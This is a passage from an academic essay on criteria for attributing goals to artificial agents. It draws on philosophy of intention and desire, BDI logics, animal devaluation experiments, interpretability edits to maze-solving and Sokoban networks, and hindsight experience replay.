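An agent can represent an absent state, and even prefer it to the present one, without doing anything about it. For example, someone may want to play basketball but spend the afternoon writing. The third condition excludes such idle desires by requiring commitment, which combines control over behaviour with persistence. Control and persistence need separate tests because an agent can have one without the other.

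### What an intention adds to a desire

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which we usually make in outline and fill in later. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) quotes three facts about intentions from Bratman's 1987 book: they control conduct, they have inertia, and we reason further from them. A desire need not have any of these features.

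In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of a plan to fly home on Sunday evening. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet a friend that afternoon, so he compares a taxi and a bus on speed, convenience and cost. If he settles on a taxi at six, he will normally at least try to take one at that time. Until then, he doesn't keep reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, because that would use up time and make it hard to coordinate his plans with each other and with other people's.

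This inertia has limits, because he has to reconsider if he learns that he can't do what he intended. But suppose he arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Reconsidering might change his mind, but it would also take time and might upset other plans. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would have abandoned after reconsidering.

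A researcher can look for inertia by giving an agent two equally good destinations, waiting until it sets off towards one, and then making the other slightly better. An agent that compares its options afresh at every step should switch as soon as the other destination becomes the better choice, while an agent with inertia will sometimes carry on. The researcher has to allow for the distance already covered, since being closer to one destination is itself a reason to continue. *Intention beyond desire* (2023) describes four experiments in which people played navigation games with two equally desirable destinations. The players persistently pursued one goal in ways that a purely desire-driven agent did not.

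The exclusion of incompatible options is less useful as a test. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with one another, given what the person believes, but that a person can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper when there is only time for one. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but it is reasonable to try for both because each is hard to hit. Bratman concludes that the player cannot intend to hit each target, despite trying to. Under the four conditions, hitting each target could still be a goal, because the player uses one hand to pursue it until the target is hit or can no longer be hit. An agent therefore doesn't fail this check just because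 it pursues two incompatible states.

Sinhababu disagrees with Bratman about what intentions are made of. He thinks an intention combines a desire with a belief that acting a certain way in a certain situation would make the desired outcome more likely. The desire and belief must also be ready to start the action, without further reasoning, once the agent believes the situation has arisen. This dispute matters less for machines, because Sinhababu is describing human psychology and accepts that an artificial agent's intentions could be made of something else. His account also implies that an agent can intend something it considers very unlikely, so low confidence in success is poor evidence that an agent lacks a goal. For example, a basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out intends to score.

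### Persistent goals

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to specify when an agent can drop a goal. They wanted principles that could guide the design of artificial agents. Their central concept is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out in logical symbols. Leaving out the symbol for the agent, the definition for a state of affairs p is:

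PERSISTENT-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

BEL stands for belief, and the symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and □ mean "not", "and", "or" and "always". If p is an open door, the three clauses require the following:

- **GOAL(LATER p):** In every future that the agent has chosen to aim for, the door is shut now and open at some later time.
- **BEL(¬p):** The agent believes that the door is not open now.
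- **BEFORE(…):** If the agent ever stops having this goal, it must first come to believe that the door is open or that it will never be open.

An agent violates the last clause if it forgets about the door when a bell rings, or if it gives up because a second attempt would be tiresome. Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker, relativised commitment, which the agent may drop under some further condition, such as no longer needing anything from behind the door.

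The second clause excludes the goal of keeping an open door open. It also causes a problem for repeated actions, because an agent that has just swung an axe believes it has done so, and so can't have the persistent goal of having just swung it. Creel suggests the agent should intend each action for the sake of an outcome it has not yet brought about, such as a deeper cut in the tree.

The last clause concerns the future, so a researcher can't confirm it from a snapshot of the agent's internal activity. The agent may not know whether the clause holds either. Creel points out that it may therefore be wrong about its own commitments. Even if the agent can report a commitment, its report is not conclusive evidence that it has one.

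### Foreseen side effects

A patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending to be in pain. A definition of commitment should distinguish what an agent intends from the side effects it expects, but such a definition is surprisingly hard to write.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the futures that an agent aims for must be among those it believes possible. If a dental patient aims to get a filling and believes that every possible future with a filling includes pain, then every future the patient aims for includes pain. Pain is therefore a goal in the logic's basic sense. It need not be a persistent goal, which an agent must keep at least until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. A patient who learns about anaesthetic can drop the goal of pain without believing either that the pain has happened or that it never will.

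The solution is incomplete, and Creel says Cohen and Levesque admit this. If the patient never hears of anaesthetic and goes through with the filling, the pain can meet all three clauses.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (belief, desire and intention), avoid the problem at an earlier stage. Every world the patient believes possible must have a corresponding world among those the patient aims for, but the patient may also aim for worlds that don't correspond to any believed possible. The filling can be painless in one of these additional worlds. Pain is then not a goal, because a goal must hold in every world the patient aims for.

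A researcher can apply the distinction without the logic by removing the side effect and watching what the agent does. Suppose the lock clicks whenever the corridor agent turns the key. The agent may represent the click in advance, and a probe may find this representation whenever the agent sets out to open the door. If someone oils the lock so that it turns silently, an agent whose goal was to open the door should behave as before, while an agent whose goal was the click should try to make the lock click again.

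### How firmly an agent holds on

Rao and Georgeff use "goal" for a desire that the agent has chosen and believes achievable, and "intention" for what it has committed itself to trying to bring about. Their intentions are therefore closer to goals under the four conditions. They distinguish three strategies for keeping an intention, which would lead to different behaviour in the corridor:

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | If the lock jams for good | If the agent no longer wants the door open |
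|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | It keeps trying | It keeps trying |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | It may stop | It keeps trying |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the outcome as a goal | It may stop | It may stop |

The first two outcomes in the column for the jammed lock assume that the agent has noticed the jam. An open-minded agent may stop there too, because Rao and Georgeff require it to believe that its goals are achievable. In their notation, the rule for single-minded commitment to an outcome φ is:

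INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]

Here ◇ means "eventually", U means "until", "inevitable" means on every future path, and "optional" means on at least one. This agent may drop its intention once it *stops believing* success is possible, whereas an agent with a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense must keep it until it *believes* success is impossible. An agent that is unsure whether the lock will ever turn may give up under the first rule but not the second.

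An agent can also combine strategies, and Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such an agent could stop wanting the door open, but once it had decided to use the key, it would not look for another way in. A researcher who offered it a crowbar and saw no change might wrongly conclude that it was rigidly committed to having the door open.

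### When commitment pays

In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff tested these strategies in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent has to put tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack reports that Kinny and Georgeff showed commitment can be useful, and describes a larger experiment that replicated and extended theirs.

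The agents in the larger experiment had more to think about. They could carry several tiles at once, but this used fuel faster, and they had to refuel at a station. They scored more if the shape of a tile matched the hole, and they could build stockpiles. Pollack used 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every significant change it perceived. Pollack ran 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each of the 154 combinations, or 7,854 trials in all.

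More committed agents tended to score higher. The table compares the most and least committed agents at six of the rates of change. The t statistic is the difference between their average scores divided by the estimated error in that difference, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | t statistic | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | No |
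| 5 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.73 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.16 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | No |

In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little time. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by deliberating. But in a very fast world, both agents failed at nearly everything, and each missed opportunity mattered more. Pollack called the difference between the agents "not enormous" even where it was statistically significant, and found that beyond a certain point, more commitment didn't improve performance.

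These experiments measured how useful commitment is, not whether an agent has a goal, but they suggest where to look for inertia. An agent that can replan instantly, or that developed in a world where little changed, has less to gain from resisting reconsideration. If it switches to a better route at every opportunity, it isn't committed to its routes, but it may still be committed to the door. To find out, the researcher has to check whether the door remains its destination while the routes change.

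### Persistence without control

Persistence alone is not enough for a goal. Munindar Singh showed this in his criticism of Cohen and Levesque, which Creel describes. His example was a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should be on top of Mount Everest.

Cohen and Levesque had proved that an agent's persistent goal will come about if the agent never wrongly believes that it has come about, and doesn't come to believe it impossible before dropping it. The proof assumes that no agent keeps a goal for ever, so Singh must eventually drop the goal about Kohl. By the definition of a persistent goal, he can drop it only after coming to believe either that Kohl is on the summit or that Kohl never will be. The theorem's conditions rule out the second belief, so he must believe that Kohl is on the summit. Since he is never mistaken about this, Kohl must be there, even though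 neither of them has tried to get him there.

Rao and Georgeff noticed a similar weakness in their own first theorems. A blindly committed agent must eventually drop its intention and may do so only if it believes it has succeeded, so it is bound to end up with that belief. They point out that this holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. In a later theorem, they therefore require the agent to perform only actions it intends, and not to forget what it believed about the results of those actions.

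An artificial agent might store a description of an open door unchanged for a thousand steps because nothing overwrites it. To show that the description is a goal, a researcher has to show that the agent's behaviour depends on it.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists developed a test of this kind to distinguish goals from habits. Abel and Ho separate goals from desires, which may not affect behaviour, and from habits, which may affect it without being rational. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food could be acting on a goal, because it expects the food and wants it. Or it could be acting out of habit, pressing when it sees the lever because food has followed in the past. Its behaviour during training would look the same in either case.

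In the experiment that Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The researchers then gave one group pellets paired with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. A control group received both the pellets and the injections, but at separate times. The paired group came to eat fewer pellets than the control group. When both groups later had access to the lever, which no longer produced pellets, the paired group pressed it less.

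The final test had to be run without pellets. If the lever had still delivered them, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and this could have weakened even a habit. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were now bad. The control group shows that illness alone does not explain the drop in pressing.

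Another experiment helps to exclude the possibility that an aversion to the food makes a rat less active in general. Thirsty rats learned several responses whose outcomes differed in flavour, and the experimenters then paired one of the flavours with illness. The rats' willingness to make each response changed with the value of that response's outcome. The same happened when the experimenters instead made a flavour more attractive by pairing it with sucrose.

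After long training, rats often fail this test and keep pressing for food they would no longer eat. The usual explanation is that repetition has strengthened the link between the lever and the press until the lever alone triggers the press. This link doesn't include the food, so a change in the food's value can't affect it. Habits also form more readily when the amount of food depends little on how fast the rat presses, as when a pellet becomes available only after an unpredictable delay. Two rats that press equally often can therefore differ in whether a goal controls their pressing, and the same rat can change over time.

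A failure doesn't always indicate a habit. In one experiment, rats learned to press for a new food when they were full, and the experimenter then tested them when they were hungry, again without delivering any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how much they pressed. Rats seem to need to eat a food while hungry to learn how much more it is worth in that state. A rat may therefore have the food as a goal but not yet have the information that ought to change its behaviour.

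This matters for trained networks, many of which no longer learn once they are in use. Such a network can take into account that an outcome has become worthless only if it can keep that information in its activity. If it couldn't, it would fail a devaluation test even if a goal controlled all its behaviour. But researchers can test a network more directly by changing the candidate representation itself.

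### Editing a network that solves mazes

To intervene in the corridor case, the researcher puts the agent on square 3 holding the key, where it would go right to open the door but left to switch on the lamp. The researcher then keeps the agent's input fixed and replaces the internal activity thought to represent the door goal with activity recorded when the agent had the lamp goal. If the agent now goes left, the activity affects what it does.

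An early example comes from a network trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels in this network that seem to track where the cheese is. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By changing these numbers, the researchers could often redirect the mouse to a square of their choice without moving the cheese.

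They measured success by the normalised probability that the edited network would follow the path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The edits were less effective in larger mazes. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the researchers concluded that the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

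These results show that the channels influence the route, but not that they represent a goal. If someone convinced you that your keys were in the kitchen, you would go there, but your goal would still be to find your keys. Similarly, the edits may have changed the network's record of where the cheese was. To show that an edit changed the goal, a researcher would need the mouse to head for something else while the network still represented the cheese in its actual position.

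### Editing plans in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues studied representations of future events by reading and changing the plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In some of their examples, a few of the predicted moves are wrong but the overall shape of the plan is right. They suspect that these mistakes appear at intermediate steps of planning. If so, a mismatch between a plan read at one moment and the agent's later moves is weak evidence that the plan has no influence, because the agent may have corrected the plan before acting on it.

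In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan representation in another trained network that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They describe the representation as causal, meaning that it helps produce the actions. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. During these steps the network sometimes moves the player in cycles, which gives it more time to compute, and the researchers show that training rewards this. Someone who watched only the player during these cycles might think that the network had not committed to anything.

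Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores its plans in "path channels", each assigned a direction. High activity at a square in the "up" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will get pushed up. The connections between channels encode how each move changes a position. They extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the squares where the boxes have to go.

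The same connections can also carry negative values back along a planned path, removing its last few steps and letting an alternative emerge. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking. It resembles single-minded commitment, since the network abandons a route that won't work while the task stays the same. But the comparison is loose, because the network may discard the route before starting to follow it.

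The Sokoban experiments provide stronger evidence for the third condition than the maze edits do, because a planned push is still in the future and the network's behaviour depends on the plan. They don't show where, or whether, the network represents the solved puzzle as something to bring about. Sokoban always has the same objective, so training could have built it into the connections that construct the plans. A planned push is a step towards that objective, and changing the plan can change the step without changing the objective.

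### How interventions mislead

The most common error is to skip the intervention and assume that the network uses any information a probe can read from it. The self-touching robot is a counterexample. When the robot has no competence at a goal yet, a researcher can read that goal perfectly from the selector, but the arms move entirely at random.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a representation plays no role in the agent's behavior because editing it had no effect. The maze network seems to have had several mechanisms for finding cheese, so disabling one might have changed little while the others still worked. A researcher can edit several candidate representations together, or check whether a larger change to one of them has an effect.

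An edit can also change behaviour by breaking the network. If the corridor agent stops going to the door after an edit, it may have lost the goal, or it may no longer be able to walk properly. Replacing one goal with another is therefore more informative than deleting a goal, because random damage is unlikely to produce competent pursuit of the lamp. The researcher should also test random changes of the same size. Suppose the unedited agent goes left in 5 runs out of 100, and inserting the lamp activity raises this to 85. If random changes raise it to 10, the content of the edit probably matters, but if they raise it to 70, the edit may just be disrupting whatever normally sends the agent right.

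Even a clean edit may have changed a habit or a movement command rather than a goal. If the inserted activity only means "go left", the agent will go left from square 3 just as it would if it had the lamp goal. Starting the agent from different places helps distinguish a command from a goal. If the researcher moves the lamp to square 2 and puts the agent on square 1, an agent with the lamp goal should go right, while one following a command to go left will walk into the wall. The researcher can also block the direct route or carry the agent to another square halfway through. An agent with the lamp goal should then find a new way to the lamp if it knows one.

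Finally, persistence after an edit may come from the edit itself. If the researcher forces the lamp activity on at every step, the agent's continued pursuit of the lamp isn't evidence of its own commitment. It is better to insert the activity once and then leave the network alone. If the agent maintains the activity through a detour, and drops it when the lamp comes on or turns out to have no bulb, the persistence comes from the agent rather than the edit. Networks with no memory between steps can't pass this version of the test, because they compute everything afresh from the current input. They may still behave consistently, but only while their surroundings keep producing the same internal state.

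## Checking what reaching the goal does to learning

When the corridor agent turns the key and the door opens, three things may happen inside it. It may stop trying to open the door. It may register success, meaning that an internal state turns on because what the agent perceives matches its active goal. And it may learn, so that it behaves differently the next time it has this goal. The fourth condition requires the match to produce a learning signal, which is a signal that changes the agent.

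The self-touching robot's match signal registers that the goal has been reached, ends the pursuit and drives learning, but each of these can happen without the others. A thermostat turns off the boiler at 21 degrees and learns nothing from reaching that temperature. An agent that has to keep a door open can register that the door is open and go on guarding it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a training program outside the agent computes the reward and adjusts the network, so the network can learn from a success that no part of it has registered.

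### Testing the three effects

A researcher can test whether a match ends the pursuit by opening the door from the other side, as in the mismatch test. The researcher can test whether the agent registers success by making what it perceives differ from the door's actual state. If the agent stops when shown a convincing picture of an open door, and keeps trying when the door is open but its camera shows it shut, then it stops because of what it perceives rather than because a timer has run out.

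This doesn't show that the agent has a separate state for success. It may only have learned to stand still when its goal is the door and it sees an open one. If a probe trained to detect success with the key, the lamp and the bell also detects success with the door, the agent probably has a general signal for a match.

Learning is easier to test in a program than in an animal, because the researcher can copy the program. Suppose two identical copies both have the door as their goal and make the same movements, but the door opens for only one of them. Any later difference between them must come from the opening. However, the copy whose door opened may only have learned a fact about locks. To check, the researcher can repeat the experiment with two more copies whose active goal is the lamp. If the opening door changes them in the same way, the agent is updating its world model and the change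 has nothing to do with reaching a goal.

### Desire as what drives learning

One reason to make learning part of what a goal is comes from Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) uses Radioman against the popular theory that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Radioman has the disposition but doesn't seem to want the radios on. He could meet the first three conditions if he imagines the radio playing beforehand and looks for a socket when he finds it unplugged. The fourth condition would exclude him, as long as the sound of the radio doesn't reinforce what he did.

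Fred Dretske connected desire with reinforcement in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he held that desires determine which states of affairs will drive reward-based learning, but did not turn this into a complete theory of desire. Timothy Schroeder did so in 2004, arguing that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In 2014, Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder defended a version of this theory in which wanting something for its own sake means that one's reward system treats it as a reward. They define a reward as whatever triggers this kind of learning.

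They first identify desire by its familiar effects on action, feeling and attention, and then look for whatever in the brain produces those effects. A chemist might likewise identify water by its familiar properties and then look for its composition. Schroeder thinks a single structure produces all the effects of desire, the reward system, which releases the chemical messenger dopamine. He argues that this system's output is a learning signal, not pleasure. Some evidence supports him about pleasure, since certain drugs cause it without acting on the reward system, and rats deprived of the system still seem to enjoy tastes. He concludes that desire is a mechanism for reward-based learning, and that its links with action and pleasure are only its usual effects.

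A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies a weak step in this argument. Psychologists call anything that reinforces behaviour a reward, while in everyday speech a reward is something a person wants and has usually earned. The theory of reinforcement shows what desire is only if these are the same thing, and the reviewer doubts that they are. The review adds that dopamine signals respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and that about 14% of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least when the animal may be able to control those stimuli.

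Learning signals in artificial agents can also reflect things other than reaching a goal. Colas and colleagues distinguish agents that reward themselves for achieving their own goals from agents that reward themselves for novelty or surprise, and point out that the second kind need not represent any goals. If the corridor agent learns a lot when the door opens, that may be because it hasn't seen an open door before.

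A theory of desire also might not apply to goals at all. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) argues that desires that involve feeling are quite distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers conflate the two. If so, Schroeder could be right about desire without having shown anything about goals.

### Desires without learning, and outcomes nobody hears about

The reward theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or being disposed to bring them about, as long as representations of sunny days drove its learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as hard to swallow. Schroeder can reply that the nature of desire is for science to discover, and that it may surprise us. The four conditions avoid this problem because they also require commitment.

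The opposite case is a creature that desires things but can't learn from getting them. Someone who has lost the capacity for reward-based learning through an injury might still walk to the kitchen for water when thirsty, and most of us would say that they want water. Schroeder's definition doesn't require any learning to be going on. As Pober quotes him, to desire something is to be organised so that representations of it, "if they occur, will contribute to the production of reward signals". By this definition, people still have desires while they are asleep or under anaesthetic, but it isn't clear that the injured person wants water.

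A defender could reply that no such person exists, because the same system supports both learning and motivation. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, lose motivation, and rats engineered to have no working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them artificially or stimulates them with caffeine. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* accepts these findings but not the conclusion. The findings may show only that a desire needs the dopamine system to produce action, and the desire itself could be somewhere else. The reply has little force for machines anyway, since an engineer can switch off learning and leave everything else running.

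Another objection concerns outcomes you never hear about. Suppose you meet a stranger on a train, hope that her operation goes well, and never learn what happened. The success of the operation can't produce a learning signal in your brain. But on Schroeder's theory the signal comes from representing the outcome, so it is enough that your brain *would* have produced the signal if you had heard the good news. That seems a good answer, but it works less well for a desire that rules out hearing the news, such as wanting a friend to keep a secret from you without your ever finding out that the secret existed. If you came to believe that your friend had done this, it would no longer be true.

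An artificial agent could easily have a goal whose outcome it will never observe. Suppose it has to make sure that a door is open at midnight, but it shuts down at eleven. It might fit a timer to the lock, test the timer and replace the battery. Those steps would be good evidence that it is committed to the goal, but it would never register that the door's state matched the goal, because it would be off by then. A researcher could keep it running past midnight to find out whether it would register the match.

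### Why the signal fades

Like the fully trained self-touching robot, an agent that learns from its successes may show almost no learning signal when it reaches a goal. In many systems the signal depends on surprise:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

Pober describes an experiment from 1992 in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever after a light blinked. In early trials, their dopamine neurons responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice.

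A researcher who records from a well-trained agent only at the moment of success may wrongly conclude that success has no effect on it. Making success uncertain helps avoid this mistake. Suppose an open door earns a reward of 1 and the lock jams on half of all trials. Once the agent has learned these odds, an open door should produce a signal of 0.5 and a shut door a signal of −0.5.

Pober thinks the timing also shows that Arpaly and Schroeder identified desire with the wrong part of the reward system. The system computes both the arriving reward and the expected reward. A desire has to get us to act before we have what we want, and only the expected reward is available then. In one of Pober's examples, Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it is far too sweet. The original theory implies that he didn't want the bar, since it gave him no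 reward. On Pober's revision he did want it, because his reward system computed an expected reward for it. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it, arguing that expectations are predictions and so can be true or false, while desires can't be either.

Pober's argument about timing is convincing, but it supports the second and third conditions more than the fourth, since they already require the goal to be active and in control before the goal state is reached. The argument also doesn't show that expected reward is the goal of an artificial agent. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, but the policy ran straight through it.

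### Learning from a goal the agent did not reach

In goal-conditioned learning, the simplest reward is 1 when the agent achieves its current goal and 0 otherwise. The designer needs only a yes-or-no test for each goal, but an agent that never succeeds gets only zeros and has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for learning from these failures. When an episode fails, the learning algorithm also stores it under a goal the agent did reach and learns from it as a success. If you shoot a hockey puck and it passes to the right of the net, you have still learned how to score in a net further to the right.

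Suppose the corridor agent starts on square 3 with the door as its goal. It picks up the key automatically when it steps on square 1. It has only four steps, too few to reach the door at square 5.

| Step | Action | Result | Reward if the goal is an open door | Reward if the goal is to hold the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Square 2, no key | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Left | Square 1, with key | 0 | 1 |
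| 3 | Right | Square 2, with key | 0 | (goal already reached) |
| 4 | Right | Square 3, with key | 0 | (goal already reached) |

Only the goal differs between the last two columns. To learn from the rewards, the agent can keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation, given the goal. After each step it computes

error = reward + 0.9 × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

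and moves the estimate by, say, half the error. The factor 0.9 makes later rewards count for slightly less, and there is no next action once the agent has reached the goal. Suppose every estimate starts at 0. With the door as the goal, every error is 0 and nothing changes, however often the algorithm replays the episode. With the key as the goal, the first replay raises the value of going left from square 2 to 0.5. The second replay raises it to 0.75 and also raises the value of going left from square 3, to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The failed attempt at the door has begun to teach the agent how to fetch the key.

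This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not where those actions lead. Going left from square 2 leads to the key whatever the agent's goal was. The learning algorithm must, however, be able to learn from actions chosen for other goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise. This lowers the reward by 1 at every step but doesn't change the best behaviour in episodes of fixed length.

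"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested the method on a row of bits, each 0 or 1, which the agent flips one at a time until the row matches a target. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same algorithm easily solved rows of 50 bits, which have about a thousand trillion possible states. A simulated robot arm also learned to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Its reward depended only on whether it succeeded, and the trained policies then worked on a physical robot.

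Relabelling can't supply a first example of an open door if the agent has never opened one. *GCHR* (2025) defines the set of goals available for relabelling at step t as

{φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}

where s_t′ is the state at step t′, T is the last step, and φ picks out the features that the goals are about. If φ reports only whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open, the episode above offers "no key, door shut" and "key, door shut". To get from these to an open door, the agent has to generalise. A table with separate estimates for each goal can't do this, but a neural network that takes the goal as an input sometimes can. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal through random exploration falls exponentially with its distance, so an agent with a distant goal may go on learning only from its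 failures.

Relabelling also complicates the fourth condition. The agent learned from reaching the key, but the learning algorithm chose the key as a goal only after the episode. Evidence that an agent learned from reaching a state therefore doesn't show that the agent was trying to reach that state. Comparing copies with different active goals is also unreliable, because an agent trained with relabelling could learn how to open doors from an episode in which it was trying to reach the lamp. A researcher who knows that the training included relabelling should rely on other tests.

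### Whether goals or rewards come first

In the table above, the goal determines the reward. GRAIL and the self-touching robot also follow this order, choosing a goal and then rewarding themselves for a match. But *Where do goals come from?*, by Matthias Rolf and Minoru Asada, puts rewards first and treats goals as abstractions from them.

Rolf and Asada reach this view by elimination. An agent that starts without goals needs information that distinguishes what is worth achieving from everything else. If a teacher provided it, the agent would not be developing goals by itself. Statistics about what the agent senses show what is common, not what is desirable. The remaining source is reward. On this account, a goal describes what the agent already finds rewarding and doesn't make anything rewarding.

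They also argue that an agent can't learn goals without learning to detect the effects of its own actions, since it has to compare the two. Their formula for the reward combines both:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

Here c is the context and a is the action. The function h picks a goal to suit the context, f gives the outcome of the action, and the first term penalises the distance between the goal and the outcome. The other two terms allow some contexts and some actions to be better than others regardless of the goal. If the key lies on square 1, then h(c) = 1. Ignoring the other two terms, a walk that ends on square 3 earns −(1 − 3)² = −4, and one that ends on square 1 earns 0. The learning method starts from the rewards and looks for functions h and f that would explain them. In one experiment, the reward depended only on how visually striking the scene was, but the method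 still arrived at a representation of objects as things to reach for and of the agent's hand as the thing that reaches them.

Rolf and Asada prove that they can rewrite any reward function in this form, so a successful rewriting is no evidence that the agent represents the goal in question. The goal may be merely attributed to the agent. Their own agent is different because it uses the learned functions to choose its actions.

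The evidence from people mostly supports the view that goals determine rewards. Molinaro and Collins review studies in which the same outcome is more or less rewarding depending on the person's goal. Runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they had set themselves. When the items in a set are valuable, people tend to be faster at picking the best one and slower at picking the worst. The most relevant finding for the fourth condition is that people can immediately treat a new, otherwise neutral outcome as valuable because it fits their current goal, and learn from it, even though no history of reward explains why it should reinforce anything.

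Molinaro and Collins describe goal selection as a choice based on value. People may learn this value from experience or infer it, and it sometimes goes back to innate bodily needs. Someone might decide to become a doctor partly because of the salary and the comforts it would bring. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that this makes the theory somewhat circular, because goals and rewards determine each other.

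The circularity seems harmless if the two processes happen at different times. Past rewards can influence which goal an agent adopts, and that goal can then determine what counts as success. The self-touching robot works this way, because its recent improvement on a goal affects how likely it is to select that goal again. Rolf and Asada explain where a set of goals comes from, while GRAIL's designers explain how an agent learns to achieve one. The fourth condition concerns only how an agent learns to achieve a goal, so an agent can meet it however it acquired its goals.

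### An agent that can no longer learn

Developers often train an agent, freeze its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and then put it to use. Suppose they do this to a corridor agent that meets all four conditions. It fetches the key and opens the door exactly as before, but opening the door no longer changes its parameters. Does it still have the goal?

Taken literally, the fourth condition implies that a frozen agent, one whose training has been switched off, has no goals. This is hard to accept, because the agent's representations, plans and persistence are the same as they were before training stopped. It would also mean that developers could remove every goal from a dangerous agent by switching off its training, without making it any less dangerous. The strict view does identify a real difference, since the frozen agent can't improve with practice, but this concerns how the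 agent will develop rather than what it is trying to do now.

Another answer, which Butlin (2022) defends in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection. He starts from Dretske's account of action. When a bird learns to eat red pellets, for example, a state of its visual system correlates with red pellets and comes to cause pecking because of that correlation. Butlin objects that a program trained to label photographs meets the same requirements, since its internal "panda" pattern comes to cause the label "panda" in the same way, yet the program pursues no goal. He therefore adds that the system must have learned to produce outputs because they contribute to its success over a whole episode, for instance by making later rewards available. The frozen agent meets this requirement, since it learned to go left for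 the key because that led to the door.

Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or design might play the same role as learning, and Butlin concedes that there is more to say in defence of the learning requirement. A hand-written version of the corridor planner, for example, replans when something blocks its way and stops when the door opens, but it has never learned anything. It seems odd to deny that it has a goal while granting one to a trained network that works the same way inside. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* similarly reserves the word "agentic" for policies that turn out to compute their actions in a certain way, such as by planning towards an internally represented goal.

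An agent's learning history also does not show *which* goal the agent has. The CoinRun agent's history, for example, fits both a goal of getting the coin and a goal of reaching the right-hand end. A researcher can use the history to list candidate goals, but needs the other tests to choose between them.

The remaining answer is that registering success is enough. The frozen agent has its goal as long as a match still does something inside it, such as ending the pursuit or making way for the next goal. The three answers give different results for several of the agents discussed so far:

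| Agent | Learns from a match now | Learned its behaviour | Registers success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-touching robot in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same robot with its learning switched off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hand-written planner that checks whether the door is open | No | No | Yes |
| Trained network that reaches the door but has no internal check | No | Yes | No |
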